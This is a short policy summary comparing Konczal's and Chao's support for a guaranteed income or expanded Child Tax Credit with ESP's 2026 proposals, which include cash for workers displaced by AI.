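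Konczal has no traceable statement on a universal basic income (UBI), but he supports a guaranteed income, which is regular cash without work requirements, often for a targeted group. He and Chao name "a guaranteed income or an expanded CTC" (the Child Tax Credit) among the policies that give people real financial security. That agrees with ESP's position, but Konczal and Chao offer it as a remedy for the high cost of being poor, while ESP's 2026 papers also propose cash for people whom AI displaces. Chao's brief warns that employers and governments shouldn't use such payments to justify replacing workers, and it doesn't call for a UBI either.
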